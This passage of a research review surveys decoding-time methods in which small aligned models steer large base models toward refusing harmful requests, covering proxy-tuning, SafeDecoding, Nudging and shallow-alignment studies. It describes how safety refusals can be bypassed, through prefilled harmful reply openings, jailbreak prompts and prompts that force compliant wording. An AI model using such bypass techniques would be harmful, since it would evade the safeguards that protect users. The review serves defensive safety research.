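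The improvement over the base models came from prompting as well as tuning. For TruthfulQA, Liu and colleagues gave the anchor, but not the two base models, a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the question) to be honest and avoid harmful content. The logit difference therefore included the prompt's effect. This could be useful for refusals, because a base model tends to ignore safety instructions, but an anchor that follows them could pass the effect on through its logits. Liu and colleagues did not measure how much the prompt contributed.

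To see which words the method promotes, they compared the 13B base model's token probabilities with those of the steered version on TruthfulQA. They considered only tokens that appeared at least 100 times in the replies. The ten that rose the most fall into five groups:

| Use in the reply | Tokens, each with a typical phrase |
|---|---|
| Declining to answer | "personal" (as in "I don't have personal") and "provide" (as in "I cannot provide") |
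| Correcting the question | "common" (as in "is a common myth") and "There" (as in "There is no scientific") |
| Hedging | "several" (as in "depending on several factors") and "While" (as in "While some people may") |
| Urging care | "respect" (as in "is important to respect") and "It" (as in "It's important to") |
| Introducing or adding points | "Additionally" (as in "Additionally, it is important") and "Here" (as in "Here are some of") |

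Most of these words belong to the careful, slightly lecturing style of a chat model, and two come from phrases that decline to answer. "Provide" comes after "I cannot", so the offset is still changing how the sentence continues after the reply has turned into a refusal. "I" and "cannot" are missing from the list, perhaps because they also appear in many ordinary sentences where the offset does little.

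The offset changed the base model's top choice for 13.5% of tokens in arithmetic, 17.3% on AlpacaFarm, 18.0% on TruthfulQA and 24.6% on ToxiGen, most often at the start of a reply. Liu and colleagues found that steering only the first few tokens had limited success, because the base model tended to revert to endless repetition. This problem is less serious for a refusal than for a helpful answer, because a refusal can end after a sentence.

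They also varied the offset strength between 0.2 and 2. Truthfulness kept rising as the offset grew, while informativeness peaked at 0.4 and then fell. They suggest that a little tuning helps a model address the question, but too much makes it decline to answer. A stronger offset would probably also make the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, though they didn't test this.

### Blending a helpful anchor with a harmless one

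In 2023, Mitchell and colleagues had tried a more flexible way to control this trade-off. They trained two anchors from Llama-2-7B on human comparisons of chatbot replies collected by the AI company Anthropic. One anchor learned from comparisons of helpfulness and the other from comparisons of harmlessness. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets the blend:

$$\text{softmax}\left(z_L + \lambda\,(z_{\text{help}} - z_S) + (1-\lambda)\,(z_{\text{safe}} - z_S)\right)$$

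At $\lambda = 1$ only the helpful anchor steers the target model, and at $\lambda = 0$ only the harmless one does. The two offset strengths add up to 1, so strengthening one anchor weakens the other.

Mitchell and colleagues applied the blend to the 7B and 70B base models and had GPT-4 judge the replies for helpfulness and harm. As $\lambda$ changed, helpfulness and the share of harmful replies rose or fell together smoothly. At the same share of harmful replies, the 70B model was more helpful than the 7B model.

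This is closer to a test of refusal than ToxiGen is, since Anthropic's data includes requests for help with harmful things. But GPT-4 scored how harmful the replies were, and a reply can be harmless because it refuses, misses the point or gives safe advice. The experiment shows that two 7B models can adjust the harmfulness of a 70B base model's replies, but it does not show how often that model refused.

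Their main experiments help explain why a larger base model would improve the trade-off. They combined pretraining at one size with tuning at another in the Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon families, using base models of up to 180 billion parameters. A larger base model mainly improved the accuracy of replies, while a larger tuned pair mainly improved their helpfulness. Steering a large base model with a small pair achieved nearly 70% of the accuracy gain from replacing the small tuned model with the large one. If refusal follows the same pattern as helpfulness, it will depend more on the small pair than on the size of the base model being steered.

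### Training the small model as a reward

Proxy-tuning reads an implicit reward off two existing models. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, instead train one small model to give the reward directly. They start with an ordinary language model and pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Training raises the total log-probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. Direct preference optimization does nearly the same thing, but measures both responses against the model as it was before training. GenARM drops that comparison, so there is nothing to subtract during generation:

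$$\tilde P(y_t) \propto P_L(y_t)\,P_R(y_t)^{1/\beta}$$

$P_R$ is the probability from the small reward model, and $1/\beta$ serves as the offset strength. Each token now takes two model passes instead of three.

At first sight a log-probability looks too restricted to stand in for any reward, since probabilities must add up to 1. Xu and colleagues prove that it isn't. For any reward $r(x,y)$, define

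$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \log \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}$$

The exponentials of $\hat r$ add up to 1, so $\hat r$ is the log-probability of some distribution. The subtracted term doesn't depend on the response, so the best model under $\hat r$ is also the best under $r$. The proof shows that a suitable reward model exists, but training may not find it. GenARM still multiplies probabilities one token at a time, so it loses the same information about how a reply will continue.

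Dropping the subtraction matters for refusals that the small model had already learned in pretraining. In the previous section's invented three-word example, proxy-tuning gave "I" a probability of only 0.45 when the small base model already favored it. If a reward model had the same logits as the anchor, GenARM's formula at $\beta = 1$ would give 0.93. But the formula would also add everything else the small model had learned, including its less reliable factual knowledge.

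Xu and colleagues tested GenARM on Tülu 2, a family of open models built on Llama 2. They used a 7B reward model to steer models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 805 general requests. At 70B, GenARM recovered more than 70% of the improvement from preference training when GPT-4-based scoring compared each model's replies with those of the 7B version. When the replies were compared with GPT-4's own, it recovered about 60% after correcting for reply length and 50% without the correction. All the steered models had already been instruction-tuned, so GenARM only had to supply the last stage of training, and a raw base model would be harder to steer.

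For safety, they trained separate 7B reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and used both to steer Alpaca-65B, another instruction-tuned model. The formula multiplies in both rewards, each raised to its own exponent. They tested harmlessness exponents from 0 to 5, the upper end being much stronger than proxy-tuning's 1. GPT-4 compared the replies with those of the unsteered model on 500 prompts, and changing the exponents shifted the results between more helpful and more harmless. GPT-4's judgments are preferences between pairs of replies, so they can't be converted into a refusal rate.

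Combining rewards can weaken refusal. In one example, a user asks how to post a tweet that looks as if the president wrote it. A model trained only on harmlessness data refuses outright. The steered model, with equal weights on the two rewards, advises against it and suggests a parody account. That may well be the better reply, but a string-match test could count it as a failure to refuse.

Later work on this approach has mostly been about balancing several goals. *PARM* (2025) replaces GenARM's separate reward models with a single one that takes the user's priorities into account, and *UniARM* (2026) extends this idea.

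### Choosing among the large model's own continuations

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, keep proxy-tuning's pair of small models but leave the large model's probabilities alone. The large model writes several short continuations, and the small pair scores each reply so far by

$$\log \pi_A(y) - \log \pi_S(y)$$

The software scores partial replies with the same implicit reward, keeps the highest-scoring ones, has the large model extend each in several ways, and repeats until the replies are complete. A typical setting keeps four partial replies and samples four continuations of five tokens from each. The small pair only scores text that has already been generated, so it doesn't need to share the large model's vocabulary or access its logits.

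The search can only choose from what the large model writes, which is a weakness for refusals. In the worked example, the large model opens with "I" 9% of the time, so 16 samples would include at least one such opening 78% of the time. If it did so only 1% of the time, the chance would fall to 15%. Proxy-tuning can promote a token that the large model would almost never choose. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the anchor had learned to put four hash signs before each final answer, and the steered models did so in more than 99.7% of replies.

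Zhou and colleagues used a pair of 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models to steer models of up to 8 billion parameters. Search beat the proxy-tuning formula at writing summaries. The formula beat search at making film reviews positive when the models shared a vocabulary, with an offset strength of 4, the highest of the five values they tried. They suggest that changing sentiment mostly means swapping individual words, whereas a good summary depends on longer stretches of text. A refusal depends heavily on its opening words, so changing token scores directly probably works better for refusals than search does.

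They also used 7B pairs to steer much larger instruction-tuned models. Llama-3-70B-Instruct's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 34.4% to 37.9%, although the small models won only about 10% on their own. The proxy-tuning formula mostly gave results between those of the weak and strong models. None of these tasks tests refusal. Ding, Wang and colleagues later used Monte Carlo tree search, a more elaborate way of exploring possible continuations, in *W2S-AlignTree*, again to match general human preferences.

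### Building the steering into speculative decoding

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, aim for the same combined distribution as proxy-tuning but sample from it differently. Ordinary speculative decoding reproduces the large model's own output, so using an aligned small model to propose tokens would lose the alignment. It would also be slow, because the large model would accept fewer of the proposed tokens. When a 125-million-parameter model proposed tokens to OPT-6.7B, aligning the small model cut the acceptance rate from 33% to 8%.

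Their version accepts a token from the anchor with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{\pi_L}{\pi_S}\right)$$

Here $\pi_S$ is the small model after instruction tuning but before preference training. The rule compares the large model with the unaligned small model, so it doesn't penalise a token just because alignment made it more likely. After a rejection, the software draws a replacement token with probability proportional to $\pi_A(\pi_L/\pi_S - 1)$, with negative values set to zero.

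Li and colleagues give a proof that this rule samples exactly from the ideally tuned large model. But the proof assumes that the products $\pi_A\pi_L/\pi_S$ add up to 1 over the vocabulary. Their sum, $Z_t$, is generally not 1, and the resulting error can be large. In the worked example, $Z_t$ is 0.74 and proxy-tuning opens with "Sure" 1% of the time. The new rule rejects the anchor's proposal 26% of the time, and "Sure" is the only possible replacement, so the reply opens with "Sure" 27% of the time. A real vocabulary would offer more replacements, some of which might also start refusals, but the method still isn't an accurate shortcut for proxy-tuning.

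The experiments used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and scored replies with a separate reward model.

| Target model | Anchor | Reward, unsteered | Reward, steered | Seconds per reply, unsteered | Seconds per reply, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5B | 5.63 | 6.14 | 6.5 | 10.7 |
| OPT-6.7B | 125M | 3.21 | 3.88 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| OPT-13B | 350M | 3.13 | 4.06 | 9.5 | 13.6 |

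Steering made the models slower, but it was still three to five times as fast as generating several full replies and keeping the best.

The reward scores are hard to trust as a measure of safety. Unsteered Llama-3-8B scored 5.63, while versions given two kinds of preference training scored 5.62 and 4.85. Either that training achieved nothing or the reward model doesn't measure what the training was meant to improve. The 0.5B anchor's implicit reward ranked the preferred response above the rejected one only 43% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Li and colleagues report no refusal rate, and each result comes from a single run.

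### Newer base models

Proxy-tuning has worked on at least one newer base model from a different family than the anchor. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) used the difference between the tuned and base versions of OLMo2-1B to steer Llama-3.1-8B. The combination consistently beat both the 8B base model and the 1B anchor. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) tested the method on newer pairs, including Qwen3-8B steering Qwen3-14B, but only on classification and question answering.

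In 2026, Chawla and colleagues tested proxy-tuning on harmful requests, using it as a baseline for AlignBeam on Qwen3-8B-Base. AlignBeam beat it on five of six test sets, by the widest margin on requests that included background material. Part of that gap may come from proxy-tuning's subtraction step, which shrinks the offset if the small base model already refuses.

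## 2023–2025: The finding that refusal is settled in the first few tokens

Proxy-tuning runs the small models at every token, but it changes the large model's output most often near the start of a reply. Ordinary alignment training follows much the same pattern. If a refusal depends mainly on how the reply opens, the small aligned model may only need to guide the first few tokens, and the large model can write the rest alone.

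### Comparing a base model with its aligned version

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, worked backwards from replies that an aligned model had already written:

1. The aligned model answers a request with greedy decoding.
2. At each position, the base model reads the request and the aligned model's reply so far, and ranks every possible next token.
3. The researchers look up where the aligned model's actual token falls in that ranking.

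Lin and colleagues called a position unshifted if the base model ranked the aligned model's token first, marginal if it ranked it second or third, and shifted if it ranked it lower. Across 1,000 requests, 77.7% of the tokens in Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies were unshifted. Alignment therefore changed the top choice at 22.3% of positions, which is within the range that Liu and colleagues later measured for proxy-tuning. At most of those positions, the base model ranked the aligned model's token second or third, so 92.2% of all tokens were in its top three. They put the shifted share at 5% to 7% for three pairs of 7B models, although the 92.2% figure implies 7.8% for Llama 2.

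The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "Here" and "Remember". They also often included words that begin or continue a refusal, such as "sorry", "cannot", "However" and "apolog", the first piece of "apologize". (Base models are often uncertain at such tokens, and some later methods use this uncertainty to decide when to use the small model.) Factual words were mostly unshifted. In a reply about a dog breed, the base model's first choices included the breed's name, weight and length.

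The two models' predictions also became more similar as the reply went on. After about five tokens, the aligned model's next token was on average among the base model's top five, and by the end of a reply the base model gave it a probability close to 1. But at every step the base model was given the aligned model's reply up to that point. Its agreement late in a reply therefore shows that it can continue a good answer, but is little evidence that it would have started one.

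The share of shifted tokens also depends on the kind of training. *The Imitation Game* (2026), which did not study refusals, applied the same ranking method to models trained for code reasoning and found that reinforcement learning shifted fewer tokens than training on example answers.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on harmful requests. They paired each of the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI with a harmful answer from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They gave both versions of each model the instruction and a growing part of that answer, and at each position computed the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token probabilities. The divergence was far higher over the first few tokens of the answer than later on.

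In Lin and colleagues' experiment, a base model receives the start of a good reply, and its predictions mostly match the rest. Here, an aligned model receives the start of a harmful reply, and after a few tokens its predictions are close to those of a model with no safety training. Both models seem to continue whatever kind of text has already begun.

### Giving a base model the start of a refusal

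Aligned models begin their refusals in very few ways. On HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma's tuned version began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues started the base models' replies with phrases like these and let the models write the rest. The table gives the percentage of replies that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
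|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |

Starting the reply with "I cannot" eliminated about three-quarters of the base Llama model's harmful replies and nine-tenths of the base Gemma model's. The longest opening lowered both models' rates of harmful replies to about those of the aligned models, which were 0% and 2.1% with no opening supplied. "I apologize" was less effective for Gemma than "I cannot", probably because an apology can lead into an answer as easily as into a refusal.

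For anyone steering a base model, this is the most useful experiment in the literature on shallow alignment because it tests whether a model with no safety training will finish a refusal that has been started for it. It usually does, but the experiment has two limits. GPT-4 judged the replies for harm, so a reply that turned into nonsense after "I cannot" would count as harmless. The researchers also typed in the opening words themselves, whereas a small aligned model has to make the large model choose those words over the ones it would otherwise generate.

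### Why a short intervention could work, and how it fails

The mixing depth, $N$, is the number of opening tokens at which the anchor takes part. Based on the table, an $N$ of two or three might prevent most harmful replies, and an $N$ of six or seven nearly all of them, provided the anchor's choice prevails at each of those tokens. In 2026, researchers tested this directly by varying $N$. A short intervention also has little effect on harmless answers, because the large model writes the rest of each one at its normal speed and quality.

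The same evidence shows how the method can fail. If a reply starts to comply, through unlucky sampling or a manipulated prompt, the large base model has no safety training to bring it back. The small aligned model may not help much either, because if its alignment is shallow, it will also tend to continue a compliant opening. The logit difference between it and the small base model then shrinks, so running proxy-tuning at every token may add less protection than it appears to.

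### SafeDecoding

In *SafeDecoding* (early 2024), Xu, Jiang and colleagues built a defence that steers only the opening tokens to protect chat models from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They noticed that even when a jailbreak worked, words such as "Sorry" were still among the model's most probable first tokens, just below "Sure".

The method first needs an expert. Xu and colleagues took 36 harmful requests from 18 categories, had the chat model answer them, and used GPT-4 to keep only the clear refusals. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model on those refusals. The expert therefore has the same size and vocabulary as its target. During generation, the procedure is:

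1. The target and the expert both read the request and the reply so far, and each ranks the possible next tokens.
2. The software takes the top $k$ tokens from each ranking, increasing $k$ until the two lists share at least five. Only the shared tokens remain candidates.
3. It gives each candidate a new score, based on its probability $P$ under the target and $P^+$ under the expert, and rescales the scores to add up to 1:

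$$\tilde P = P + \alpha\,(P^+ - P)$$

4. After two tokens, the target continues alone.

The score can also be written as $(1-\alpha)P + \alpha P^+$. For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, this is a weighted average of the two models' probabilities, with $\alpha$ as the expert's weight. Xu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 3, which is outside that range. The score becomes $3P^+ - 2P$, so a higher probability under the target model lowers a token's score.

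This behaves differently from adding logits. In the earlier worked example, the large model gave "Sure" 0.67 and "I" 0.09, and the anchor gave them 0.01 and 0.98. With the anchor as the expert, "I" would score about 2.8 and "Sure" about −1.3, so greedy decoding would pick "I". It would also pick "I" for the version of the large model that strongly preferred to comply, which proxy-tuning at $w = 1$ failed to make refuse. The large model can block a refusal word only by ranking it too low to enter the list of shared candidates, because words outside that list are never scored.

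Xu and colleagues tested SafeDecoding against six published jailbreak methods and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no refusal phrase. On Vicuna-7B, a chat model with fairly weak safety training, the attacks succeeded 40% to 100% of the time without a defence and 0% to 9% with SafeDecoding. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, SafeDecoding reduced the highest success rate from 32% to 4%.

The method reduced helpfulness and speed only slightly. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness marked out of 10, fell from 6.70 to 6.63 for Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 for Llama 2. Generation took 7% longer for Vicuna and 3% longer for Llama 2. The method was tested in 2024, against attacks from that year.

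In 31 of 250 responses, the model first refused and then complied. Xu and colleagues call this rare, but it is about one in eight. A count of refusal phrases would score such a reply as a successful defence. They also had GPT-4 rate the harm of responses from 1 to 5, and Vicuna's average stayed below 1.5 on every attack, so the problem was probably not widespread on that model. The problem would be more worrying if the target were a base model. SafeDecoding almost entirely protects models that already refuse plain harmful requests (Vicuna refused 92% of those in AdvBench), though one of the five targets, Dolphin, is an uncensored model.

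Replacing SafeDecoding's expert with a much smaller model causes problems. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) used SafeDecoding's formula to steer Llama-2-13B-Chat with a 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama model they had trained to recover when a reply starts badly. A low $\alpha$ didn't pass that ability on to the large model, and a high one severely damaged its maths performance. They blame the gap in ability between the models, partly because good tokens from the large model may not be among the small model's top tokens. The formula adds to the damage. At $\alpha = 3$, it gives a negative score to a token with a probability of 0.6 under the large model and 0.3 under the small one.

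The method switches between two lists of candidate tokens. While the small model and the combination of the two models mostly agree, the software uses the tokens that both models rank highly, or the large model's own list if its top tokens are missing from the shared ones. When agreement drops, which tends to happen early in the reply to a harmful request, the software uses all the top tokens from either model, so refusal words can be candidates even if the large model ranks them low.

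### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues think ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse after the first few tokens of a reply. People who write example refusals don't start with half a harmful answer and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening to learn from.

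*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. When a model trains on an example token to which it gives probability $p$, the push on that token's logit is proportional to $1 - p$. In the worked example, the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.09, so the push is 0.91. If it gave the next word of the refusal a probability of 0.95, the push on that word would be only 0.05. The paper proves a general version for any model that becomes nearly certain of each token once a refusal has begun.

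Real base models are less certain than the proof assumes. On 256 harmful instructions, the probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to the next token of a refusal rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. That is high for open-ended text, but it still leaves the training signal at about half its maximum. The argument therefore explains why training changes the predictions for later tokens less, but not why it would hardly change them at all.

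Lyu and colleagues also question whether depth is the right measure. A model tends to continue the current text at any point in a reply, and they found that a model well into a refusal can still be turned towards harmful text. Mixing in the small model for more tokens would not by itself fix that.

### How shallow is it really?

The strongest support for the shallow view comes from an experiment that changed only a model's output layer, which turns its final internal state into logits. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) trained an adjustment to this layer of a Llama 2 base model to imitate the chat version's token probabilities. On AdvBench, the 7B base model's share of harmful responses fell from 66% to 0%, the same as the chat model's. In arithmetic, the adjusted model solved 14% of problems, compared with 23% for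 the chat model.

So for blunt requests, the base model's internal state already held enough information to tell when to refuse, and training only had to connect that information to the right words. This is consistent with Kissane and colleagues' finding of a refusal direction in base models. Chen and colleagues also tested a prompt from Lin and colleagues, which contains a system instruction and three example exchanges. It cut the share of harmful responses to 7% without any training. The examples probably account for most of that drop, because a safety instruction alone didn't help the base model that Chawla and colleagues tested.

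There is good evidence that safety training can affect more than the first few tokens of a reply. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a harmful answer switches to a refusal partway through, mixed with harmless requests to preserve the model's other abilities. When a reply already began with 5 to 40 tokens of harmful text, the original model went on to produce harmful content 42% to 57% of the time, compared with 3% to 5% for the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning caused little loss on general benchmarks.

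*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much training lowers the log-probability of each token in an unsafe reply. A staged training schedule raised the average reduction between positions 20 and 100 from 3.3 under baseline training to 9.0. If these are natural logarithms, a reduction of 3.3 makes a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely, so even the baseline training had a considerable effect deep into the reply.

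Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found something similar in the logit difference itself. On harmful requests, the divergence between the aligned and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 1.8 at the start of a reply to about 0.5 later, which is the usual pattern. They then amplified what remained. At every step, they took the tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did, and changed their logits to

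$$z_{\text{aligned}} + w\,(z_{\text{aligned}} - z_{\text{base}})$$

This is the same offset as in proxy-tuning, but applied to the aligned model itself. When replies began with a few harmful tokens, the share that continued harmfully fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, while most benchmark scores moved by less than two points. The logit difference later in a reply is therefore small but still favours safe continuations, and amplifying it enough can steer the reply. This is the best argument for keeping an anchor running after the opening. However, Bach and colleagues took the offset from a pair of 8B models and applied it to the aligned one. A small pair's late differences may be less reliable on a large base model.

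Deeper training helps a lot, but it does not make refusal reliable. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) measured how often models refused when their replies already contained 500 tokens of harmful text. The tuned version of Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on four test sets. A version trained with Qi and colleagues' method refused 47% to 61% of the time.

Yet the models could still recognise harm well after the first few tokens, when refusal is usually settled. Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn into the middle of a reply. From the model's internal state at that marker, a simple classifier could tell harmful replies from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy. When allowed to continue from the marker, most well-aligned models refused more than 95% of the time. The method relies on what a model learned to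 associate with the marker during chat training, so it would more naturally help a small aligned anchor than a base model.

The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reasonably concludes that the evidence fits shallow alignment in selected models but doesn't establish that later training changes only style.

The first few tokens of an answer matter less when a model reasons before answering. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) had four reasoning models write several chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, then several answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed much more often than answers from different chains, so the reasoning partly determined whether the model refused. They then examined 32 prompts per model where the chain made the most difference. In a version of Llama 8B trained on another model's reasoning, the first sentence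 of the chain often settled whether the model refused, while in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained to reason about safety rules, the decision formed gradually.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) creates this delay deliberately by training a model to assess a request before deciding how to respond. The effect of the training spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. The finding about the first few tokens is also harder to apply to diffusion language models, which fill in many positions over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) found that refusal words gain some probability even in replies that end up unsafe, and that safe replies are the ones in which those words persist from pass to pass.

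The first few words are still the obvious place to intervene in a base model that starts answering immediately, but newer base models may not always answer at once. Olmo-3-7B, for example, reasoned about a request before refusing when its reply opened with a certain form of "Okay". In such a model, an anchor that stopped intervening after three tokens would influence only the start of the reasoning. The base model alone would generate the rest, including the decision whether to refuse.

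## 2024–2026: Letting the small model step in only at some tokens

A fixed mixing depth trades off catching replies that go wrong late against leaving harmless answers alone, so several methods decide at each token whether the small model should step in. Some base the decision on how certain the large model is of its next token, and others on how much the models disagree.

### Nudging

Fei and colleagues built Nudging on the observation that base models tend to be uncertain at the tokens that alignment changes. They applied Lin and colleagues' ranking method to Llama-2-70B, Gemma-2-27B, OLMo-7B and their tuned versions, and recorded the base model's top probability at each position. Where that probability was below 0.1, the two versions' first choices differed more than 90% of the time. A threshold of 0.5 caught over 80% of the shifted positions while flagging only 11% of all positions. (An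 earlier version of the paper gave over 90% and under 15%, for Llama-2-70B on maths problems.)

They also checked whether a small tuned model could stand in for a large one at these positions. The 70B chat model's first-choice token was among Llama-2-7B-Chat's top three 65% to 83% of the time, depending on the test set. The range was 58% to 88% for the smallest Gemma model and only 38% to 47% for OLMo's 1B model.

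The procedure needs one setting, a threshold that is usually 0.3 or 0.4:

1. The base model writes the reply for as long as its top probability stays at or above the threshold.
2. At the first position where it falls below, the anchor reads the request and the reply so far, and drafts up to 16 tokens.
3. If the draft reaches an end token, the software appends all of it and the reply is finished.
4. Otherwise, the software keeps only the first word of the draft and the base model resumes.

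Fei and colleagues insert whole words rather than single tokens because the base model sometimes completed a word fragment badly. The Llama 2 anchor often opened with "Sure", the base model added "ly", and answers that began with "Surely" were usually worse. Inserting whole words also lets the two models use different vocabularies.

The third step could matter for refusals. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" fits into 16 tokens, so an anchor with short refusals could write the whole reply in one turn. A longer refusal would pass back and forth between the anchor and the base model, and the base model might not continue it.

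The safety evaluation used the harmful requests in just-eval-instruct, a collection of open-ended prompts. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 (highly unsafe) to 5 (completely safe).

| Target and anchor | Base model alone | Anchor alone | Large tuned model | Nudging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B with 7B chat model | 3.51 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Gemma-2-27B with 2B tuned model | 1.97 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.95 |

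These large improvements on real base models are some of the most relevant results in this literature. The scores are averages, not refusal rates, so a mean of 4.95 could come from one reply in 80 scoring 1 or from one in 20 scoring 4. The anchors' perfect scores also suggest the requests were easy. Fei and colleagues left OLMo out of this test because its 1B anchor was less safe than the 7B base model it was meant to steer.

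On just-eval-instruct, the anchor generated 15.7% of the tokens for Llama 2, 5.5% for Gemma 2 and 17.9% for OLMo. These shares cover both general and harmful requests, and the share in refusals is probably higher.

Nudging was 18 times as fast as proxy-tuning on 100 maths problems, and nearly 10 times as fast as averaging the two models' probabilities. But all three methods ran through an API, where the server processes the whole text again on each call, and Nudging needs far fewer calls. The base model wrote 16 tokens at a time, and the software discarded between 48% and 76% of them because they came after an uncertain position. Fei and colleagues expect Nudging to run at close to the base model's own speed on a machine that holds both models and keeps their intermediate results in memory. Proxy-tuning would also run faster on such a machine, so the 18-fold advantage shouldn't carry over.

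### When the base model is certain to comply

Nudging runs the anchor only when the large model is uncertain, but a base model can give compliance a high probability. In the earlier example, the large model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.67. With a threshold of 0.4, Nudging accepts "Sure" without running the anchor, which would have refused with a probability of 0.98. Proxy-tuning at $w = 1$ refuses in the same situation. In the version of the example where the large model strongly favors complying, "Sure" has a probability above 0.99, so no practical threshold would cause the anchor to run.

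The same problem can come up one word later. Suppose the large model is uncertain at the start and the anchor inserts "I". If the large model then gives "would" a probability of 0.9, it continues without the anchor and does not refuse.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SecDecoding*, tested how much a single word achieves by forcing chat models to begin their replies to 100 jailbreak prompts with particular words. Starting with the neutral word "I" reduced the attacks' success rate from 85% to 46% for Qwen2-7B, but only from 85% to 70% for Vicuna-7B. Starting with "I'm", which commits the reply to a refusal, reduced it much further, to 19% and 38% respectively.

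Nudging may have scored so well on safety because a base model has dozens of plausible ways to begin a reply. Even if nearly all of them comply with a harmful request, the probability is spread over so many openings that none may reach the 0.4 threshold. Uncertainty about wording is then enough to bring in the small aligned model. This should work for a bare question, which is what Fei and colleagues used. It is less likely to work if the prompt fixes the wording, for instance by telling the model to start with "Sure, here is" or by showing worked examples in one format. Further training on answers in a standard format could have the same effect. Nobody seems to have measured how often a base model's first-token probability exceeds the threshold on harmful requests, though the experiment would be easy.

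Fei and colleagues acknowledge that their rule assumes a well-calibrated base model, meaning one whose probabilities match how often it is right. Calibration isn't enough for refusals, because a base model can be perfectly calibrated about what text usually follows a request and correctly assign nearly all the probability to an answer. Fei and colleagues suggest that future rules also take the anchor's probabilities into account.

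### Anchors that make the target worse

Nudging also accepts whatever the anchor writes. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, tested how often that is justified. They studied nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, using three small tuned models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters to steer three base models of 8 to 9 billion. They ran Nudging with all nine pairings on six test sets and compared each result with the base model alone.

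Many pairings did worse than the unsteered base model. Qwen3-1.7B lowered the scores of Qwen3-8B-Base on every test set and had mixed results with the other two base models. The Llama and Gemma anchors worked about as well outside their own families as within them. One possible reason for the Qwen result is that Qwen3-8B-Base already behaves partly like a tuned model, so a weaker model's words added little and could still make a good answer worse.

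Fei and colleagues had found a milder version of this problem with Llama 3. The tuned 8B model solved 73.3% of grade-school maths problems by itself but only 68.5% when it steered the 70B base model. They attribute this to Meta's later training, which made the small model better at the tasks themselves.

To find a warning sign of poor performance, Gan and colleagues then plotted each pairing's score against its intervention rate, the share of tokens at which the anchor stepped in. Pairings with higher rates tended to score lower, and the correlation was statistically significant on three of the six test sets (maths problems, TruthfulQA and XSTest). Pairings with rates above about 20% usually did badly.

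The correlation between intervention rate and score does not show that intervening causes the poor results. The anchor steps in when the base model is uncertain, which is likely when the task is hard or the reply has already become confused. Either would raise the intervention rate and lower the score. Each test set also has only nine pairings, which share three anchors, so one poor anchor can produce much of the correlation.

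An experiment by Gan and colleagues suggests the same. They stopped all interventions once the intervention rate passed 15%. Accuracy on maths problems fell for all four pairings they tested, in one case from 0.67 to 0.58, when it should have risen if the interventions were doing the damage. They call a high rate a symptom of bad suggestions rather than the cause of poor performance. They propose that a bad suggestion leads to confused text, which makes the base model uncertain again and triggers more suggestions. That is plausible, but the cap doesn't test it, because it removes good suggestions along with bad ones.

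They also rejected mismatched vocabulary as an explanation, because the pairings' scores did not correlate significantly with how often the anchor's word was among the base model's top 50 tokens. With only nine pairings, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

For refusals, a low intervention rate isn't reassuring either, because it may mean that the two models work well together or that the base model is complying so confidently that the anchor doesn't intervene.

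### BlendIn

Gan and colleagues' remedy, BlendIn, keeps Nudging's trigger but changes what happens next. When the base model's top probability is below 0.4, the software averages the two models' probabilities instead of inserting the anchor's word:

$$P_{\text{blend}} = \alpha P_A + (1-\alpha) P_L$$

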